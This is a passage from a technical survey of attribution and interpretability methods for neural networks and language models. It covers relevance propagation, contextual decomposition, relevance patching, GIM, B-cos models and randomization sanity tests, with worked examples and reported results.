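$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3, \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) = 4, \quad y = h_1 + 2h_2 = 11.$$

Of the output's 11 units, $h_1$ supplied 3 and $h_2$ supplied 8. Input $x_1$ contributed 4 to the value of $h_1$ and $x_2$ contributed −1, so the relevance of $h_1$, which is 3, splits into 4 and −1. The two inputs contributed equally to $h_2$, so each gets 4 of its 8. In total, $x_1$ scores 8 and $x_2$ scores 3, which add up to the output of 11.

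Gradient times input gives the same scores, since the slopes are 4 and 3. The two methods agree in every ReLU network without biases. We can write a unit's relevance as its activation times a coefficient, $R_j = h_j \rho_j$. For an active unit $h_j = z_j$, so the denominator cancels and leaves $R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\rho_j$, which is the chain rule for gradients. Inactive units have zero relevance and zero slope. LRP therefore makes the same errors here. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 7 rather than 8, because $h_1$ stops at 0 instead of falling to −1.

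Biases are one source of disagreement. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ at $x = 2$, the input contributes 4 and the bias −1. If the −1 stays assigned to the bias, the input scores 4, as with gradient times input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, generally leave it there but note that one can also divide it among the inputs, which would lower the score here to 3.

Smooth activation functions make a bigger difference. Because such a function $f$ has one input and one output, the identity rule passes all the relevance through. This replaces the local slope $f'(z)$ with $f(z)/z$, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. For $\tanh(4x)$ at $x = 1$, gradient times input gives 0.005, while the identity rule gives 0.999, which is the effect of removing the input. But for $\tanh(4x_1 + 4x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, each input scores about 0.5, although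 removing either one barely changes the output. The rule divides the inputs' combined effect among them, so an input's score can differ greatly from the effect of removing that input alone.

Other rules are meant to reduce noise. The $\gamma$-rule gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones. Achtibat and colleagues use it only in vision transformers, because they saw no noise in language models. Rules that keep only positive contributions can produce scores that hardly depend on the later layers, a fault that randomization tests can detect.

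### Normalization, products and softmax

Transformers contain operations that the basic rule does not cover. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Early versions of LRP for transformers left out the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

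Normalization divides the residual stream by its size, so doubling the stream leaves the result unchanged. As a result, gradient times input scores across a normalization layer always add up to zero. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), with length 5, so its first coordinate becomes 0.6 after normalization. For that 0.6, gradient times input assigns 0.384 to the first coordinate and −0.384 to the second. The usual remedy, from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the length as a constant, as direct logit attribution does, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

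Products cause double counting. In an example from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, an input of 3 feeds both a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 360, because it credits the full product once through the query and once through the key. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. When a head multiplies attention weights $A$ by values $V$ to get its output $O$, the weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$ receives

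$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}},$$

and the values receive the other half. Queries and keys share relevance in the same way. Halving gives the right removal effect in the example because the input feeds both factors. An input that feeds only the query would also get half, although removing it would still wipe out the whole product.

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual attention scores. If $a_i$ is the score of token $i$, $s_i$ its weight and $R'_i$ the relevance that reaches the weight, then

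$$R_i = a_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

This rule doesn't conserve total relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. They reason that a softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so it contains a hidden bias that should absorb some relevance. But the rule is still gradient times input for this one layer, so saturated attention remains a problem. In the earlier example, where a score of 6 gave a token almost all the weight, the score would receive only 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015 of each unit of relevance that reached the weight. *XAI for Transformers* avoids the softmax by treating attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance to the values, so its method, known as CP-LRP, can't explain why a head attended to a particular token.

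AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass. Edin and colleagues compared it with gradient times input on six datasets and five Llama and Qwen models. They measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted probability after removing the top-ranked tokens, and AttnLRP scored higher in 29 of the 30 combinations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.61 with Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.39 for gradient times input and 0.40 for integrated gradients.

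#### Different scores for the same function

Relevance rules can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on the order of operations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one factor would lower the output by 24 in both cases. The order also changed AttnLRP's scores in a small image classifier whose attention had no softmax, so that its matrix products could be grouped either way. The scores under the two groupings had a correlation of 0.79.

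You et al. also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP scores with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on SST, a set of short film review excerpts, and 0.25 and 0.26 on the longer IMDb reviews. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers.

These figures don't show which method is better, because You et al. also ran a test that removes many tokens in ranked order. It measures how much more the output falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed first rather than last.

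| Ranking | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Exact effect of removing each token | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Ranking tokens by their exact individual effects did worst on both datasets. When several words carry the same evidence, removing any one of them has little effect, so this ranking places them all too low, while relevance rules give each word a share of the relevance.

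The rules may still be incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP rules for transformers ignore positional encodings, which represent each token's position, and that this breaks conservation.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition works forward instead of backward. A researcher chooses a group of inputs and splits every activation into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a remainder $\gamma$. Both parts then pass through the network together. A linear layer acts on each part separately. An activation function $f$ mixes them, so the method needs a rule to separate them again. One such rule, for functions with $f(0) = 0$, averages the group's effect without the remainder and its effect with it:

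$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(\beta) + f(\beta + \gamma) - f(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma' = f(\beta + \gamma) - \beta'.$$

In the two-layer example, let the group be $x_1$ alone. At $h_1$, the parts are 4 and −1 before the ReLU and 3.5 and −0.5 after it. At $h_2$, they are 2 and 2 both before and after. The group's part of the output is 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 7.5, and the remainder is 3.5. The score of 7.5 is the average of 7, the drop in output when $x_1$ is removed, and 8, the output from $x_1$ alone. In deeper networks, the rule applies this average at each layer, so the final score may not equal the average for the whole network.

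Contextual decomposition runs forward, which makes it easy to score a phrase as a unit. If the score for "not good" is very different from the sum of the scores for "not" and "good", the two words interact. However, each group needs its own pass, whereas LRP scores every input in a single pass. Because each step is differentiable, developers have also put contextual decomposition into training losses.

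DecompX, a related method, carries a separate vector for each token through the network. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BERT models for news topics, film reviews and hate speech. Its comprehensiveness scores were 52, 58 and 45 percentage points, compared with 15, 18 and 19 for gradient times input. Shapley value sampling, which runs the model on many altered copies of each text, scored 44, 58 and 45. A decomposition can therefore match a perturbation method that takes far more compute, at least on short classification tasks.

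### Relevance patching

The coefficient $\rho$ makes it possible to combine LRP with attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the change in a component's activation between two prompts, but multiply it by the propagation coefficient instead of the gradient:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\rho_a.$$

This relevance patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The implementation treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the normalization factor constant, use the identity rule for activation functions, and halve the relevance at the multiplicative gates in Qwen2 and Gemma 2. They use no special rule for attention, so ordinary gradients pass through it.

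They tested both methods on 100 pairs of IOI prompts that swap the two names. Each cell in the table gives two correlations with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
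| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching outperforms attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons and falls narrowly short in the other, attention in GPT-2 small. The gains are largest for MLP outputs. They are smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching was already accurate in most models. Results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the best correlation is 0.62.

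Freezing the normalization improves the match with activation patching, even though patching lets the normalization respond. This is probably because swapping one name for another changes the direction of the residual stream much more than its length. Suppose a patch turns (3, 4) into (4, 3). The length stays at 5, so the first normalized coordinate rises by 0.2. Freezing the length gives exactly 0.2, while the gradient gives 0.224 because its linear approximation wrongly implies that the length shrinks. This argument would not apply to zero ablation, which usually shrinks the stream.

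Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a method that estimated every effect at twice its actual size would still score 1. All of these figures come from a single task with templated sentences.

A second experiment searched Pythia-70M for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the compute.

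### GIM and the choice of target

Edin and colleagues changed the treatment of attention as well. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), addresses a form of self-repair inside the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If a researcher suppresses the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both scores fall together. The gradient fails in the same way. If $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to the weight $s_j$, then the slope with respect to the score $a_j$ is

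$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

which is close to zero when all the tokens with substantial weight have similar effects. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

During the backward pass, GIM divides the softmax's scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes it, which flattens the weights. If the three scores are 6, 6 and 0, the third token's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024. The product $s_1 s_3$, the only part of the sum that doesn't cancel, rises from 0.0006 to 0.012. GIM also freezes the normalization and halves the gradient at products, including those inside attention. In ablation tests on input tokens, these two borrowed rules mattered more than the new softmax rule. On BoolQ with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the frozen normalization, to 0.45 without the halving, and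 to 0.68 without the softmax change.

GIM did very well at finding circuits on one of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's two measures, which is how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers. This score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On the other measure, the distance from the full model's behavior, GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, since the distance measure ignores the sign of the scores.

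Zhang and Wang tested GIM on single attention heads and found it worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, the average error on the five most important heads rose from 18% to 55% of the range of true effects. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the true top five heads, down from 46% with attribution patching. But in one of their own comparisons, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That figure appears to describe the typical head rather than the top five, so GIM may be more accurate for most heads but less accurate for the most important ones.

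Most of this disagreement arises because the two sides want to estimate different effects. Edin and colleagues want the joint effect of components that can stand in for one another, as in an OR circuit. Exact patching of single heads measures each head's individual effect, so a method that gives each redundant head a large score looks wrong by that standard. But if a circuit search discarded both heads because each scored zero, the resulting circuit would fail.

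GIM assumes that all interacting attention scores change together. Edin and colleagues call this naive, since a real intervention may change only some of them. Halving has a similar weakness, because a head may feed mainly the query or mainly the key. Like GIM, relevance patching freezes the normalization, yet it agrees well with single patches on IOI, so GIM's errors on IOI more likely come from its changes inside attention.

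A training penalty usually needs the joint effect. If a model has two copies of a forbidden feature, each copy's individual effect may already be zero, so a penalty on individual effects would leave both in place.

### Models that decompose exactly

A different approach is to change the model so that its output splits up without a remainder. For any one input, a ReLU network computes $f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$, where both the weights and the bias depend on which units are active. Wang and colleagues remove every bias from a pretrained language model, so that $f(x) = W(x)\,x$ and each token's score is its share of that product. They also replace each linear unit with a B-cos unit,

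$$\hat w \cdot x \; \lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1.5$, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.25 produces half the output that it would in a linear unit. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task. The conversion takes place during ordinary fine-tuning.

B-cos versions of BERT were at most about 1 percentage point less accurate than ordinary BERT on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points less accurate on film reviews. Their built-in explanations had comprehensiveness scores of 64 points on news topics, 75 on film reviews and 60 on hate speech, higher than any other method's scores on the same models. These scores were also higher than any method's on ordinary BERT, but that comparison is risky because B-cos models may simply react more strongly to missing words.

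Exactness here means only that the scores add up to the output. The two-layer example also has no biases, and its scores of 8 and 3 add up to its output of 11, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 7 because removing an input also changes $W(x)$.

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025 decompose a substitute for the original model. Researchers train an auxiliary network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they build a replacement model that uses these features in place of the MLPs and fixes the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. An error term supplies whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a sum in which every earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and splitting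 the input into them requires no propagation rule.

It is unclear how well the replacement matches the original. Suppose an MLP's output in some direction is 5, and the features reproduce 4 of it. An error term of 1 makes up the difference, so the replacement gives 5 on this prompt by construction. If a researcher removes a feature that contributes 2, the replacement predicts 3, but the original MLP may respond differently because it may compute its output in another way. The graph also can't show why a head attended to a token, because the attention weights are fixed. To check a graph, researchers suppress its features in the original model and measure whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

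## Randomization tests of attribution methods

A researcher can test any attribution method by running it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the scores are much the same as those for the trained network, they can't depend on what the trained network learned. This test takes less work than a full causal sweep, but it is easier to pass, because scores can change with the weights and still be wrong.

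Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed the two standard tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An attribution for an image gives every pixel a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a picture called a saliency map. Judging these maps by eye is risky because some look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained model.

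### The two tests and their results

The weight test compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same network after the tester replaces learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They randomized all the weights at once.
- They randomized the output layer, then the output layer and the one below it, and so on down to the input. This is cascading randomization.
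- They randomized a single layer and kept the rest as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

The label test requires training a new copy of the network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it gets more than 95% of those labels right. The copy can only do this by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If the attribution map for a CT scan looked the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

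Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two pictures by their means, variances and covariance, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs against pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

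Their main model was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing. Besides the methods already described, they tested GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from gradients at a late layer, and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass.

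| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the input remains | Signs change, outline of the input remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

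In one case, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was nearly indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

The published result somewhat overstates how badly guided backpropagation fails. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the code that kept the method's maps identical when the early layers were randomized. In their own implementation, the maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

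### How the input leaks into the scores

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several more stages of randomization.

The cause is multiplication by the input. For a linear model with weights (1, 2, 0.5, −1) and input $x = (0, 0, 5, 1)$, gradient times input gives the scores (0, 0, 2.5, −1). If the weights are replaced with unrelated ones, (−0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 0.4), the scores become (0, 0, 6, 0.4). In both cases the third feature has the largest absolute score and the fourth has the next largest, so the rank correlation between the absolute scores is 1. The rank correlation between the absolute weights is −0.32. If the scores keep their signs, their rank correlation is 0.33.

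Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured this leak in *A Note about*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) had reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients give those pixels a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. These shared zeros sharply raise the rank correlation between explanations. For example, two random positive vectors have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places.

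Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 images of digits. With absolute scores over all pixels, the correlation stayed high. It dropped to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they kept the signs. The remaining 0.4 also comes from the input, since multiplying the nonblack pixels by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.424.

Part of this similarity is correct. A black pixel should score zero for any network, because replacing it with a black baseline changes nothing. The leak is a problem when someone ranks features by absolute score and treats the ranking as evidence about the weights. Edge attribution patching also ranks by absolute score, so an edge whose activation changes a lot between the two prompts can rank high even if its slope is mostly noise.

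### Backward rules that converge to one pattern

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure has another cause. Sixt and colleagues tested it and seven other methods that replace the gradient with hand-designed backward rules, including several versions of relevance propagation. All except DeepLIFT gave maps that barely depended on the later layers.

The clearest case is a rule that passes relevance down only in positive shares. Suppose every layer has two units. The first splits its relevance 0.7 to 0.3 between the two units below it, and the second splits its relevance 0.4 to 0.6. An explanation of the output "cat" starts with all the relevance at the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it at the second.

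| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the patterns from the layer above by positive weights, so the two explanations can only move closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

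$$Cv = (\gamma \cdot v)\,c.$$

The choice of output to explain affects only the number $\gamma \cdot v$, which rescales the map, and normalizing the map for display removes that effect. Randomizing the output layer also changes only the scale, since the shares in the lower layers depend on activations that stay the same.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed this in two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and in a six-layer network. They propagated two random relevance vectors down from the top of the network and measured the cosine similarity of the results at lower layers. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. On VGG-16, one rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, the failing methods produced maps with an SSIM very close to 1 relative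 to the maps for the correct class, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. If the two units split their relevance 1.5 to −0.5 and −0.5 to 1.5, the difference between "cat" and "dog" doubles at every layer. DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference input, lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic relevance rule also keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge. The result is therefore a reason to test any variant that favors positive contributions, but it isn't evidence against relevance methods for language models that use the basic rule.

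The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because setting negative values to zero makes its backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work indicating that the method tends to reconstruct the input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a related explanation, in which maps from modified backpropagation rules represent the input information used in a decision rather than scores of the inputs.

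### Objections to the tests

#### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps for trained and random networks may reflect the task rather than the attribution method. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit, so a sensible map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same. ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, because many show a single centered object.

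They built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image contains a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, the network receives two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods pass these tests.

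This evidence consists mostly of example pictures. It is compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues, because the convergence problem concerns the late layers, and Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random ones, whose early layers also differ. Their revised test also averages over the tasks an image could have come from, so a method can pass even if its maps change for only some of those tasks. They acknowledge that this may make the test too weak to distinguish between methods.

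The result can also depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same attribution method to several detectors and identified one of them as failing.

#### Noise and unchanged features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the weight test to rank methods. Several of them helped develop relevance propagation, which ranks badly on the test, but their arguments don't depend on that. They first compared the weight test with a different kind of test. On three ImageNet classifiers, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order on the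 weight test.

One reason is that noise does well on the weight test. For maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If each map is fresh noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so they benefit from this.

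Another reason is that cascading randomization changes the network less than it appears to. It starts at the top layer, so the lower layers still compute the same features. If those features don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should give the grass a score of zero before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and a random layer gives the large group a positive total contribution. The small group then contributes more than the large group only about 3% of the time, according to the formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

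Networks that add each layer's output to a running total preserve even more. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer and found that the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful attribution should therefore hardly change. Transformers have the same additive structure, so randomizing a single late layer of a language model should also preserve much of a faithful attribution.

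Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomization has any effect on an attribution, but not which of two methods that pass is better. Their arguments do not remove the objection to the rules that converge, because Sixt and colleagues got nearly the same map when they left the network intact and changed only the class to be explained. Such rules perform well on blurred ImageNet photographs, but this may be partly because a map that outlines the object in a single-object photograph can do well without distinguishing between classes.

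### Revised weight tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposed two replacements. The smooth version averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that a method gains less from noisy scores. This reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the original differences between methods, but apparently not most.

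The efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much this entropy rises when all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, then $q = 0.25$. A random network's output is less certain, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become less orderly too.

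However, a histogram does not record where the scores are. The maps (5, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 5) have the same entropy, so a method whose map changed from the first to the second would get $q = 0$, the value for no change.

The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient methods, the opposite of the original finding. It also generally gave random attributions lower scores than the original test did, though in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) or a relevance rule scored lower than random. Hedström and colleagues then rated the tests by checking whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 settings, and the smooth and efficient versions improved on it only slightly, to 0.62 and 0.65. All ten attribution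 methods changed to some degree when the weights changed, so the weight test excludes none of them if it is used as a yes-or-no test.

### Tests on transformers

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on a BERT model trained to classify sentences from film reviews. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with a version that omits the multiplication by the input. Omitting the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomized maps on Inception but made little difference on BERT, where the median cosine similarity to the original attribution was near zero for both versions once the layers were randomized. Training on shuffled labels also changed BERT's attributions.

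Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the difference between images and text by how text attributions add up. A token's score is a sum over the hundreds of entries in its vector, where positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so no single entry stands out the way a bright pixel does. But the comparison between images and text uses two different measures. Cosine similarity keeps the signs of the scores, and when the researchers used signed rank correlations for the images, the correlations were near zero with and without multiplying by the input. The study is also small, with additional checks on only ten examples. It gives some evidence that gradient methods on text classifiers depend on the weights, and its advice to compute scores with and without the input is easy to follow.

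More recent tests cover transformers for other kinds of data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between attribution maps before and after cascading randomization of HiT, an image classifier. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but low similarity shows only that the regions depend on the weights.

A better design measures the effect of an intervention in both the trained and the random network. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) does this for networks that plan delivery routes. The test disturbs the stop with the highest attribution and counts how often the network's next decision changes. In trained networks, it changed in roughly half of the steps. This rate was at least 3.5 times that of random networks for encoders built on graphs, but only about 1.7 times for the attention encoder. This implies that the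 random attention encoder changed its decision in roughly 30% of steps. Part of what looks like a faithful attribution therefore comes from the architecture, which a test on the trained network alone would not have shown.

### Comparison with random attributions

Testers can also leave the network alone and randomize the attribution. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, take the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, remove or replace the others, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

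$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. If the full review scores 0.78, an empty one 0.50 and the kept words 0.72, then 79% of the signal survives. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50% is chance.

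Missing tokens damage random sets about as much, so this comparison is fairer than a raw deletion score, but it still depends on the replacement value. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, both by deleting the other tokens and by replacing them with text from other examples. The table gives win rates in percent for four cases. The e-SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

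| Model, task and attribution | Deletion | Filling in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb reviews, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |

The first row shows the largest gap found, 44 percentage points, enough to turn an apparently faithful attribution into one slightly worse than chance. It is an outlier, since the median gap for attention over 21 combinations of model and short-text task was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. On long reviews, filling in usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because a review cut to a fifth of its length is so unlike normal text.

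With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In the worst examples, the gradient scores were highest for opening words such as "a", not for "gorgeous". Basu and Chakraborty call results below 50% anti-faithful, but "no better than random" describes most of the 18 more accurately, since nine were within five points of 50% and only two were below 40%.

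The win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. For gradients in GPT-2 on e-SNLI, it was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time on this three-way task, which is chance level, so these attributions explain guesses. In three models, the win rate had almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) with how well the chosen tokens matched the words people had marked as important, which supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

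A poor attribution can still have a high win rate. If every random set of tokens preserves 20% of the signal and the attribution's tokens preserve 30%, the win rate is 100%, even though the attribution misses most of what the prediction depends on.

### What a pass establishes

A faithful attribution method must be sensitive to the weights, provided that the new weights change what the output depends on, but a method can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful. For example, reversing the sign of every score from a faithful method makes evidence against the answer look like evidence for it. Because the signs are reversed for both the trained and the random network, the correlation between their scores stays the same, and the reversed method passes the test by the same margin as the original.

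Methods that pass randomization tests still make large errors. The gradient changes clearly when the weights change, but saturation can make gradient times input close to zero for an input that the output depends on.

Passing the weight test gives even less assurance about weights that a developer later trains against the attribution. The test draws new weights at random, whereas an optimizer searches for weights that lower the score. Suppose the model is $\tanh(wx)$ and a penalty on gradient times input pushes $w$ from 4 up to 10. At $x = 1$, the score falls from 0.005 to less than a millionth, while removing the input still changes the output by almost 1. The optimizer could lower the score because the score depends on $w$. For the same reason, randomizing $w$ after training would change the score again, so repeating the weight test would not reveal the problem, but removing the input and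 measuring the output would.

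## Penalizing attributions in the training loss

A developer sometimes knows in advance that a model should ignore part of its input. In one widely used set of skin photographs, about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a colored patch and none of the cancers do, so a network can do well by detecting patches. An attribution penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the patch's attribution score, so training directly pushes that score down.

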